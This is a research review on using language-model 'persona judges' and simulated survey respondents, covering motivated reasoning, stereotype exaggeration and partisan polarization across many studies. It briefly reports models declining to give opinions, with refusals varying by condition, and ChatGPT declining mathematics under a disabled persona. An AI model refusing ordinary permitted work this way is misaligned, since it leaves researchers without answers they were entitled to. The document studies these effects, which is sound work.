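People engage in motivated reasoning when they treat evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want to reach, such as their party's position. Psychologists contrast this with reasoning that aims at accuracy, where the quality of the arguments determines the conclusion.

A faithful persona judge would show motivated reasoning wherever the person it simulates does. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American political experiments with ten models in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. The original experiments had 8,558 participants in total and varied the information accompanying a policy. In one experiment, some participants learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation later, which encouraged them to side with their party. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the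 policy, which was meant to encourage accuracy.

For each experiment, Pate and colleagues averaged opinions under every condition and used Kendall's tau to check whether the conditions that raised support among people also raised it in the models.

| Topics of the experiment | Models with enough answers (of 10) | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Energy law | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 |
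| Oil drilling and immigration | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and education | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

Only three of these 22 correlations were positive and statistically significant, and none was strong. But the models had no personas in the main tests. A model with no assigned party has no party loyalty for the experiment to arouse, so this result is weak evidence about how a model playing a committed Republican would respond. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with assigned identities seemed to show motivated reasoning.

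The results on argument strength are more relevant, because every persona judge has to compare arguments. In the experiment on oil drilling and immigration, the models' ratings of the arguments correlated with people's at 0.23 to 0.52. In the experiment on tax cuts and education, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.18, and none was significant.

The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. Across conditions, the correlation between how much stronger people found the arguments for the policy than those against it and how much they supported the policy was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. For models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Asking models to explain their reasoning strengthened this correlation in most cases but didn't make their opinions more like people's.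 An experimenter could test a persona judge for the same weakness by having it score both debaters before it gives a verdict, then counting how often it sides with the debater it scored lower.

The models often declined to give an opinion, and only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered often enough in all four experiments. Refusals also depended on the condition. In the energy experiment, for example, Claude 3 Haiku refused only when the prompt encouraged it to side with its party. Averages of the remaining answers would therefore not be comparable across conditions. Asking the models for reasons removed most of the refusals.

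The only test with personas is in an appendix. For the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, the researchers gave some of the models ten characteristics, including party, ideology, income and interest in energy politics. No correlation with people exceeded 0.24, and none was significant. This is weak evidence against persona judges because the experiment had only 12 conditions. Even GPT-4o mini's correlation of 0.50 without a persona was not significant. The personas also matched the original participants only as a group, and they didn't include anyone's prior opinion of the two technologies, the information that mattered most in Pohl and colleagues' experiment.

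### Biased weighing or repetition?

Suppose a persona judge is assigned the belief that masks don't work, reads a good argument that they do, and still concludes that they don't. It may have ignored the argument and repeated its assigned view. It may have weighed the argument fairly and found it too weak to overturn a strong belief. Or it may have given the argument less weight because it was unwelcome, which would be motivated reasoning. The judge's confidence can help distinguish these explanations.

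Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, says:

**odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence**

An argument's strength is how many times more likely its evidence would be if the claim it supports were true than if it were false. A judge who is 90 percent confident that masks don't work has odds of 9 to 1. An argument of strength 3 for masks should cut those odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and an equally strong argument against masks should raise them to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. The table compares these results with those of judges who treat some or all arguments as having a strength of only 1.5.

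| Judge, starting at 90% confidence | After an unwelcome argument | After a welcome argument |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs both fairly | 75% | 96% |
| Discounts both equally | 86% | 93% |
| Discounts only the unwelcome one | 86% | 96% |
| Repeats its assigned view | 90% | 90% |

An experiment therefore needs to present equally strong arguments for each side separately and record the judge's confidence before and after each one. Default judges could help match the arguments, since two equally strong ones should move a neutral judge equally far.

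Unequal discounting isn't always a bias, however. Someone who is confident that masks don't work has a legitimate reason to doubt a source that reports the opposite, just as most people would doubt a report that the Earth is flat. An experimenter can rule out doubt about the source by telling the judge to assume the data are accurate and asking only what they show.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes *motivated numeracy* experiments, in which people see a small table of results where a quick reading suggests one conclusion and the correct calculation supports the other. Imagine that 40 of 200 mask-wearers caught a virus, compared with 15 of 50 people without masks. The raw counts make masks look harmful, but the infection rates are 20 percent with masks and 30 percent without. A biased mask skeptic might stop at the counts. If the labels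 are swapped, so that the counts favour masks and the rates don't, the same skeptic has a reason to calculate further.

A judge that merely repeats its view would also answer that masks fail in both versions. A third table, in which the counts and the rates both clearly favour masks, would distinguish this judge from the biased one. The biased judge should answer that the table favours masks, because neither the counts nor the rates can be misread to fit its view, while the repeating judge would still answer that masks fail.

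Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, applied a similar idea to four AI agents that analyse data by writing and running code. The agents had no personas, only the beliefs they acquired in training. Each agent examined 20,000 invented health records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. Beforehand, the agents considered alcohol the more likely cause.

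In one dataset the exposure was harmful, but a faulty statistical adjustment could hide the harm. The agent GLM-5.2 based its answer on that adjustment in 72 percent of vaccine runs and 40 percent of alcohol runs. It may have been treating the adjustment as correct for vaccine data whatever the result, so Yang built another dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 then used the adjustment in none of the vaccine runs and 20 percent of the alcohol runs. Treating the method as correct in every case can't easily explain that change. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, never based its answer on the faulty adjustment, so not all agents behave this way. Yang describes the evidence for motivated reasoning as suggestive.

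An equivalent test for a persona judge would use two versions of each debate, one with a flaw in the argument for masks and the other with the same flaw in the argument against them. A judge that objects to the flaw only when it appears in the argument its persona opposes is weighing the arguments unevenly.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) tests people for motivated reasoning without measuring an argument's strength. It asks participants for a middle estimate of some quantity, one they think is as likely to be too high as too low. They then see a message that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message is reliable. A fair reasoner has no reason to trust either message more, so any difference in trust indicates motivated reasoning. A persona judge could take the same test if it can give a sensible middle estimate in character.

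Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, instead vary the order in which people receive information, including party endorsements of ballot measures. Order shouldn't affect a fair reasoner's final belief, but people who learn early which side their party supports could interpret all later information in light of it. An experimenter running this test on models would also need to subtract the order effect found in default judges.

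None of these tests can show that simulated people respond as real people do without human results for comparison, and the human evidence is disputed. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* follows earlier research in arguing that skill with numbers can make it easier to explain away unwelcome data. But *Bayesian or biased?*, which compared people's political beliefs with what Bayes' rule would predict, found that more analytical thinkers came closer to the unbiased answer. If a judge became more biased when its persona was described as good at statistics, it might be reproducing how real people behave or only a popular theory about them.

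## Does naming a group move a judge towards that group's judgments?

Naming a group often brings a judge no closer to that group's judgments, and for some groups it moves the judge further away. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on matters of taste, where members of a group disagree and there is no correct answer. Among models trained to follow instructions, the largest move away from a group's judgments came from telling the judge to rate the offensiveness of comments as a Black woman.

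The study used 7,210 short texts that 971 people had already rated on five-point scales. They rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness. Each text had about six ratings, and the raters had reported their gender, age, race and education. Twenty-three open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, then rated the same texts. Some prompts included no persona, while others gave the judge one or two attributes, such as being White and 35 to 39 years old.

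The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of the five answers instead of asking it for a single rating. This gave them a spread of ratings to compare with the spread within the group.

### Comparing one spread with another

Two groups can have the same average rating even when their members' ratings are spread very differently. In one Reddit comment in the data, the commenter hopes that male politicians will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was on a five-point scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 1 ("very offensive"), and both groups averaged 0.375. The men all chose the second or third point, whereas two women chose the lowest, one the third and one the highest.

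The *earth mover's distance*, or EMD, measures how much of one spread has to move, and how far, to turn it into another:

**EMD = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|**

P₁ is the share of the first spread at the lowest point of the scale, P₂ is the share at the lowest two points, and so on. The Q terms are the corresponding shares for the second spread. The men's running totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the women's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The absolute differences add up to 1, the same as moving every rating by one step.

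The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so Occhipinti and colleagues define a similarity score:

**s = 1 − EMD / 4**

Identical spreads score 1, and the men and women in the example score 0.75 against each other. The effect of a persona is the change in this score, measured against the ratings of the group it names:

**Δs = s with the persona − s without it**

A positive Δs means the persona moved the judge towards the group. The table gives the scores for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rating the same comment. The researchers published two of these scores (0.91 for the man persona measured against the men and 0.67 for the woman persona measured against the women), and the others can be calculated from their published probabilities.

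| Llama's persona | Score against the men | Score against the women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Man | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Woman | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both personas have a positive Δs for their own group, but the man persona matches the women better than the woman persona does. With the woman persona, Llama put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all", leaving almost none for the "very offensive" rating that one woman gave. Eight people's ratings of one comment are weak evidence, but they illustrate a weakness in Δs. A persona can improve the score without capturing anything specific to the group, and this can be detected only by comparing it with the wrong persona.

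### The default judge isn't neutral

Without a persona, all the base models (trained only to continue text) and most of the instruction-tuned models (trained further to act as assistants) matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. Averaged over the three tasks, every model matched raters with a college degree most closely. Models matched men and women about equally well.

The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the scale.

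Part of this gap comes from the data. Fewer Black and Asian people rated each text, and a spread of one or two ratings is harder to match than a spread of five. When the researchers kept only one random rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank and a few base models were no longer closer to White raters. The racial gap remained in every instruction-tuned model, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. Whether models were closer to college graduates depended on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high-school education or less.

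Experimenters often treat the default judge as a neutral control. On matters of taste, at least, it already resembles some people more than others.

### Which groups gain from a persona

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, plus one available only with instruction tuning. Personas improved the average score of ten of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse.

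That near-zero average for instruction-tuned models combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Personas moved these judges towards the judgments of White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and away from those of Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Personas moved the base versions closer to all of these groups.

The losses were concentrated in offensiveness ratings, where Δs was −0.074 for Black raters, −0.035 for Asian raters, −0.035 for women, and −0.087 for Black women. A Δs of −0.074 means that the judge's ratings ended up further from the group's, by as much as moving 30 percent of the probability one step on the rating scale. Black raters were the only group with a reliable loss on intimacy (−0.018), and no minority group had a loss on politeness.

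Larger models matched people better overall, but their size had almost no correlation with how much a persona helped.

The researchers also tried an interview format, in which the character states its own attributes before answering. This made Δs negative for all 16 groups in the instruction-tuned models and barely affected the base models. The gains for White people and men therefore depend on how the persona is phrased, while the losses for Black raters appear with both phrasings.

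Even with personas, the base models scored lower on average than the instruction-tuned models did without them. The gap without personas was 0.077, and personas raised the base models' scores by only 0.014 on average.

### Exaggeration and a general push

Occhipinti and colleagues explain the losses by comparing how much each group differs from the average rater with how much the persona shifts the model. Black raters scored the offensiveness of comments 0.052 above the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Black persona raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about one and a half times that difference. Women rated only 0.003 above the average, so a faithful persona would hardly have changed the ratings, but the woman persona raised them by 0.039.

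Exaggeration alone can't explain why the Black persona made the match worse. If the default judge's average rating equaled the overall human average, it would be 0.052 too low for Black raters. Adding the persona's 0.080 would make it 0.028 too high, which is a smaller error. The persona makes the judge's average rating less accurate only if the default judge already rates offensiveness more than 0.012 above the overall human average.

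The instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings do seem to have been too high before any persona was added. Across judges and personas, the more a persona raised the ratings, the more similarity the judge lost (a correlation of −0.93). *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in three models, with and without personas. Under almost every persona, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled as hate speech more than half of the posts that human annotators considered merely offensive.

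Without a persona, the models rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Almost any increase therefore brought the models' ratings closer to people's, whichever group the persona named. Only five of the 11 personas that the researchers checked shifted the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

Subtracting one persona's shift from another's removes this general effect and leaves the difference in how the model's judgments shift for the two groups. The table shows these differences, calculated from the published averages.

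| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

On offensiveness, the base models reproduced the racial difference almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it and added a difference between men and women that hardly exists. This result fits the researchers' conclusion that personas move judges towards a stereotype. The other tasks fit it less well, because both kinds of model reversed the racial difference in politeness, and the instruction-tuned models came closer than the base models to the real racial difference in intimacy.

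### What instruction tuning changes

Other evidence also points to *post-training*, the instruction tuning and related training that a base model goes through. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions. The models answered 59 survey questions about economics as members of six groups, defined by party, ideology, income or religion. They replied in their own words, as if to an interviewer, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer categories.

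The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size. The base models shrank them to about 70 percent, but were better at reproducing which groups differed most. The post-trained models also gave much more repetitive answers, even at a setting that makes output more random.

The researchers then asked the same models to estimate how a group's answers would divide among the options. The post-trained versions did better in two of the three pairs and about equally well in the third. Instruction tuning seems to make a model worse at answering as a member of a group but usually better at estimating the spread of the group's answers.

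One explanation is that a post-trained model always answers as an assistant, so its persona is an assistant's impression of a Protestant or a high earner. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes a model's answers less varied. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. People outside the leading companies also can't easily check whether the pattern holds in the strongest models, because those companies don't release the base versions.

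Debate experiments can't avoid the problem by switching to base models, because a persona judge has to question debaters, follow rules of evidence and give a verdict in a set format. Instruction tuning prepares a model for this kind of work.

### Stereotypes in reasoning

Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that a persona could trigger a stereotype even on questions with correct answers. ChatGPT often declined to do mathematics when given the persona of a physically disabled person, but when asked directly, it said that disability had nothing to do with mathematical ability. Its accuracy on college chemistry was 69 percent lower, in relative terms, with a religious persona than with one described only as "a human". With the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, 80 percent of the personas did significantly worse than the "human" persona on at least one set of questions, compared with 42 percent with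 GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model.

Telling the model to avoid stereotypes made little difference. Giving the persona relevant expertise, such as making the disabled person a historian for history questions, helped considerably. But a persona judge often stands in for someone without expertise, so this remedy would defeat its purpose.

Later work has made it harder to attribute every drop in accuracy to a stereotype. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas with irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Chance probably contributed to that figure, since it comes from the worst of 18 personas, but no familiar stereotype links a favourite colour to poor reasoning.

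*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) varied the wording of the persona, the format of the question and the randomness of the output for 41 personas. These settings could change which persona scored best or worst, and the format of the question mattered most. Larger models were more stable, but even in the largest one tested, Qwen2.5-14B, only about 47 percent of the questions a persona answered correctly under at least one setting were answered correctly under all of them.

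This criticism applies less to the finding about disability than to most others. Gupta and colleagues averaged over three wordings, the gap between disabled and able-bodied personas appeared in 23 of 24 sets of questions, and the disability was often the stated reason when the model did not answer. A gap of a few points between two religions, measured with one prompt, would be much weaker evidence of prejudice.

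### Can a model know a group better than its members do?

A model that imitates individuals poorly can still give a useful estimate of a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

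This is possible because a few people are a noisy sample of their group. An estimate's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. The average answer of a few randomly chosen members is unbiased, but its variance is large. If a group divides evenly over a comment, each yes-or-no answer is 50 percentage points from the true figure, and the average of four answers is typically off by 25 points. A model with a moderate, steady bias can match that. Adding more raters makes the human average more accurate but doesn't reduce the model's bias.

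These results are compatible with those of Occhipinti and colleagues. An instruction-tuned model might estimate Black raters' opinions better than three Black raters would, but still do worse when told to answer as a Black person than when given no persona. The two studies also used different tasks. Amin and colleagues had the model describe the group from outside, which is the task post-trained models usually do better in the survey experiment.

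In a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, Amin and colleagues found that the model's error grew as the group became more specific, and was larger for Black raters than for White raters. Human volunteers were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Much of the models' success therefore seems to come from judging comments well in general, and less from knowing how particular groups differ.

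Turning on a model's reasoning mode could make its estimates worse. While reasoning, models tended to shift from estimating what people would say to applying a definition of toxicity. A similar shift could be another way that step-by-step reasoning weakens a judge's persona.

### Speaking for other people

Some objections to replacing people concern accuracy. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that models learn about a group largely from text that mentions it, which outsiders may well have written. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities and compared four models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them.

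When the models answered as a person with impaired vision about what life is like for that group in America, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in that role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The models also made the groups seem more uniform than they are. GPT-4's 100 answers to a question typically covered only about three of five possible positions, and the answers of nearly every human group varied more.

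These models date from 2023, but the argument about training text applies to their successors too. The problem was weakest in the task closest to judging, in which the models rated the toxicity of a message or rewrote it positively. Their responses there were no closer to outsiders' than to members'. Wang and colleagues accept that some such uses may be permissible, for example when human labelling would cost too much.

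Better accuracy wouldn't answer every objection to replacing human participants with models. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested doing so. The stated benefits were speed, lower costs, more diverse data and protection from distressing material. Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, from conflicts that no improvement in the models could remove. People who take part in a study can refuse, complain, withdraw or report misconduct, and a simulation can't do any of this on their behalf. Researchers also interpret an answer by imagining themselves in the participant's place, which they can't credibly do with a model.

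The objection about power is fairly weak for debate experiments. People paid to judge a debate for 11 minutes have little say over the research, and Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise participation that gives people no influence. Using persona judges to find faults in an experiment before recruiting people therefore takes almost no influence away from them. The objection is much stronger when the verdicts train a model that the public will use. The laboratory could then claim that skeptics or Black women had a say in how the model behaves, when none of them did. Amin and colleagues also accept that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, even if a model would estimate their views more accurately.

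### From taste to fact

The losses that Occhipinti and colleagues measured don't apply directly to judges of COVID-19 claims. Their personas named demographic groups, whereas a mask skeptic is defined by a belief. A stated belief predicts a verdict on masks far better than race predicts a rating of a Reddit comment. Party labels are less predictive than a stated belief but more predictive than race. A factual claim also has a correct answer, which the model may have learned and could use in addition to its associations with the group.

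Demographic details can still distort factual judgments. *Belief-Sim*, a 2026 study of who is susceptible to misinformation, swapped demographic attributes in prompts and counted how often a model's answer changed. Some models changed their answers even on question sets that the researchers had designed so that demographics would not help predict human responses. Education and living area had the largest effects, and some models justified their answers with assumptions about such traits. Llama and DeepSeek models were much more sensitive to the swaps than Mistral and Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues included both education and the kind of place where the person grew up in the personas they gave their COVID-19 judges.

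*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) reports that its simulated respondents were similarly accurate across gender, age group and stage of household life, but did worst on questions that divided people and for people whose answers were unusual. A study that checks only whether its persona judges are equally accurate for men and women could therefore miss errors for people with rare opinions, including those who reject a scientific consensus.

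## Do political personas exaggerate partisan differences?

Language models prompted to answer as Democrats or Republicans usually place the two parties further apart than they are. They also understate how much members of the same party differ and overstate how strongly opinions on unrelated issues are correlated. A simulation that gets the party averages right can still make the other two errors.

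Suppose four Democrats and four Republicans each rate their support for a climate law and a mask rule from 0 to 10. The table gives each person's two ratings, with the climate law first, alongside those of a simulated public. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | 9, 7 | 5, 7 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 7, 7 |
| Simulated Democrats | 8, 8 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
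| Real Republicans | 5, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Simulated Republicans | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The simulated averages match the real ones exactly, but ratings within each simulated party vary only half as much as real ones (a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.4). A simulated person's rating of the climate law also determines their rating of the mask rule, so the correlation between the two issues is 1. Among real people the correlation is 0.67, due entirely to the difference between the parties' averages. The two ratings are unrelated within each real party.

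### How large the errors are

Argyle and colleagues made the optimistic case for simulated respondents in 2023. That same year, according to *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), Santurkar and colleagues found that models misrepresented the views of several American groups, including older adults and Mormons. Bisbee and colleagues then found that a model could match the public's average opinions while overstating how polarized partisans are. Shor and colleagues' own draft study tested 18 models on 30 policy questions and found that the models relied heavily on a person's party and did worse on rarer groups, such as Black Republicans.

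*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured all three errors in three American surveys. In the first, 622 people answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered them again ten days later. The second used 856 respondents from the 2024 General Social Survey, who answered questions on subjects such as abortion, guns and free speech. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. The researchers gave each model a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table shows the results for the first survey as multiples of the human figures, so a perfect simulation would score 1 throughout.

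| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, did worst on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which could have encouraged consistent answers, while the other two answered each question separately. Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views reduced the correlation between issues by about 15 percent at most, and made personas from the same party even more alike.

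*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the General Social Survey on 52 questions and found the same excessive correlation between issues.

The exaggeration also occurs outside American party politics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 participants in a European survey from 31 attributes each, most of them personal values. These attributes explained 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, but they produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62 percent of the human total for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers.

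The spread of opinion across a whole simulated public is a poor check for these errors, because exaggerated differences between groups increase it while uniformity within groups reduces it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports less spread among simulated respondents than among people on every question tested. Suchecki and Florès, however, found more spread than among people with Gemini on six of 15 questions, and the extra variation corresponded to differences in persona. An experimenter needs to measure the spread within each group.

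### Which statements cause the exaggeration

In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) traced the exaggeration to particular lines in the persona. They built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey in which people rate their warmth towards parties, politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. Ratings of 90 or more became statements such as "You love Democrats" in the persona, and ratings of 10 or less became statements of hate.

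The researchers first removed these love and hate statements, then the line stating party identification (for example, "You are a strong Democrat"), and finally the person's 2020 vote. The personas kept their demographic details, their ideology and the problems they considered most important. At each stage, the researchers compared the personas' warmth gap (the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other party) with the gap in the respondents' own survey answers.

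| Persona | Warmth gap compared with the survey | Judgments of the other party's character | Links between parties on a simulated social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points too wide | Almost entirely negative | Almost none |
| Without love and hate statements | About equal | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also without party identification | Too narrow | Less negative | Many more |
| Also without past vote | Too narrow | Less negative | More again |

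Some of the 15-point excess may come from converting numerical ratings into strong words. A person who rates their own party at 90 and the other at 10 has a gap of 80, but if the model treats "love" as 100 and "hate" as 0, the gap becomes 100. This would affect only people with extreme ratings, but the survey's wording makes such ratings easy to give.

When a persona stated its party, the agent attributed virtually every good trait to its own party and every bad one to the other. All the Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents did the same to Democrats. Party identification also determined whom the agents said they would follow on social media. Removing the personas' love and hate statements changed neither result, but also removing the line that stated their party reduced both kinds of partisanship.

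No version of the persona matched people on everything. The links between parties approached those of real Twitter networks only after the researchers had removed so much from the persona that the warmth gap was narrower than it is among people. The real networks are also an imperfect standard, since one consisted of state legislators and the other of people who follow politicians. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, an older model, but the pattern also held in three others, including GPT-5.4 mini.

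Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is *salience*, or how much an opinion matters to the person who holds it. A survey records that someone opposes a policy but often not whether they ever think about it, and a persona turns every answer into an instruction that always applies. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" did not make the agents less partisan, so adding other interests to a persona is unlikely to solve the problem.

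The personas in the COVID-19 debates have the same weakness, since they did not show which answers the participant cared about. The persona judge for a Republican who trusts masks might therefore have relied more on the person's party than on their stated opinion.

### Stable differences within a party

Making the model's answers more random would reduce their uniformity, but only by adding noise. In the invented example, random variation could restore the human spread within each party and reduce the correlation between the issues from 1 to 0.75. Three-quarters of the variation within each party would then be chance, so a simulated Democrat who rated the climate law at 9 today might rate it at 6 tomorrow.

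One round of answers can't distinguish this kind of variety from real differences between people. Asking again can, which is why Bang and colleagues also measured *test-retest reliability*:

**reliability = variation between personas / (variation between personas + variation within one persona's repeated answers)**

The first term is the variation between the personas' average answers. The second is the variation among each persona's own repeated answers, so a persona that always gives the same answer adds nothing to it. The researchers compared the result with the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds of the same survey.

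Tests with Qwen on the first survey included greater randomness, instructions to be diverse, and several kinds of life story. The resulting personas were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as people. The personas' repeated answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for people who answered ten days apart.

Debate experiments detect a belief reversal by comparing a judge's answers before and after the debate. If a persona judge changes its answer 15 percent of the time without hearing any argument, some of its reversals after a debate will look like persuasion when they aren't. An experimenter can estimate how many by asking the same persona for its verdict twice with no debate in between, and comparing how often it changes its answer with how often people change theirs when asked twice.

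Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting differences from its party, which they call *latent predispositions*. The method first assigns each persona a level of political engagement. A quarter of personas follow politics very closely and keep to their party's line. The others may differ from it on particular issues, and the least engaged differ on about four in five issues. For example, one strong Democrat who rarely follows politics is described as "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics" on climate, but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Each persona also gets its own priorities among six values, such as tradition and security.

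The method draws these traits at random for each persona and keeps them fixed each time the persona answers. The link to engagement comes from research on public opinion, which finds that consistent ideologies are most common among people who follow politics closely. Models seem to simulate too few people who don't. In Suchecki and Florès's data, 20 percent of people said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of the models' answers.

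Next, the method *sharpens* the model's answer probabilities by raising each one to a power and rescaling them to add up to 1. At the setting the researchers chose, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6, so the persona usually gives the same answer when asked again. Finally, the method adjusts each party's totals to match published survey results.

The researchers compared all the methods at 90 percent of human reliability so that randomness wouldn't give any of them an advantage. Their method reproduced the correlations between answers best in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, although one of those results could easily be due to chance. For Qwen on the first survey, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people, so it removed about half of the avoidable error. Adding hobbies and daily routines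 to the persona instead helped much less, so the improvement did not come from a longer prompt.

Answers can also be too stable. With latent predispositions, Gemma's answers switched sides only 0.4 percent of the time, less often than people's do. GPT-6.1-Sol's repeated answers were at least as stable as people's with every kind of persona, so its main problem was uniformity rather than noise. The new method helped GPT-6.1-Sol when the researchers adjusted its answers to match the whole public, but not when they adjusted them to match each party.

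The differences also did not extend to issues left out of the persona. A persona with unusual views on climate and banks was no less partisan on taxes, so an experimenter testing claims about masks would have to state a deviation on masks in the persona. Because the deviations are random, the method simulates a plausible public rather than the particular participants whose verdicts an experimenter might want to predict.

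### Are right-leaning people caricatured more?

There is some evidence that models caricature right-leaning people more than left-leaning people, but the evidence that they exaggerate both sides is stronger. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents based on 1,186 users of the social network X and had them reply to posts that the users had answered during the 2024 American election. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, many agents gave neutral replies. When it instead included the user's biography and 30 of their posts, DeepSeek's replies as Republican users matched their leaning about 95 percent of the time, up from about 45 percent.

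The extra detail also made the agents less realistic. Some partisan hashtags, including #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024, appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in real ones. Simulated users without a clear leaning became partisan, and the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models consistently caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. But the difference was slight for hashtags, and one of the largest exaggerations was on the left, where DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did.

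Michailidis and colleagues found a different asymmetry. With all three types of partisan statement removed, 46.0 percent of Democratic agents and 22.4 percent of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of Twitter users in 2012, 33 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives followed people on the other side. By that standard, the simulated Republicans were fairly realistic, but the simulated Democrats were too willing to follow the other side. A later field experiment found no difference between the parties in people's preference for their own side, so it isn't clear that a faithful simulation should show one.

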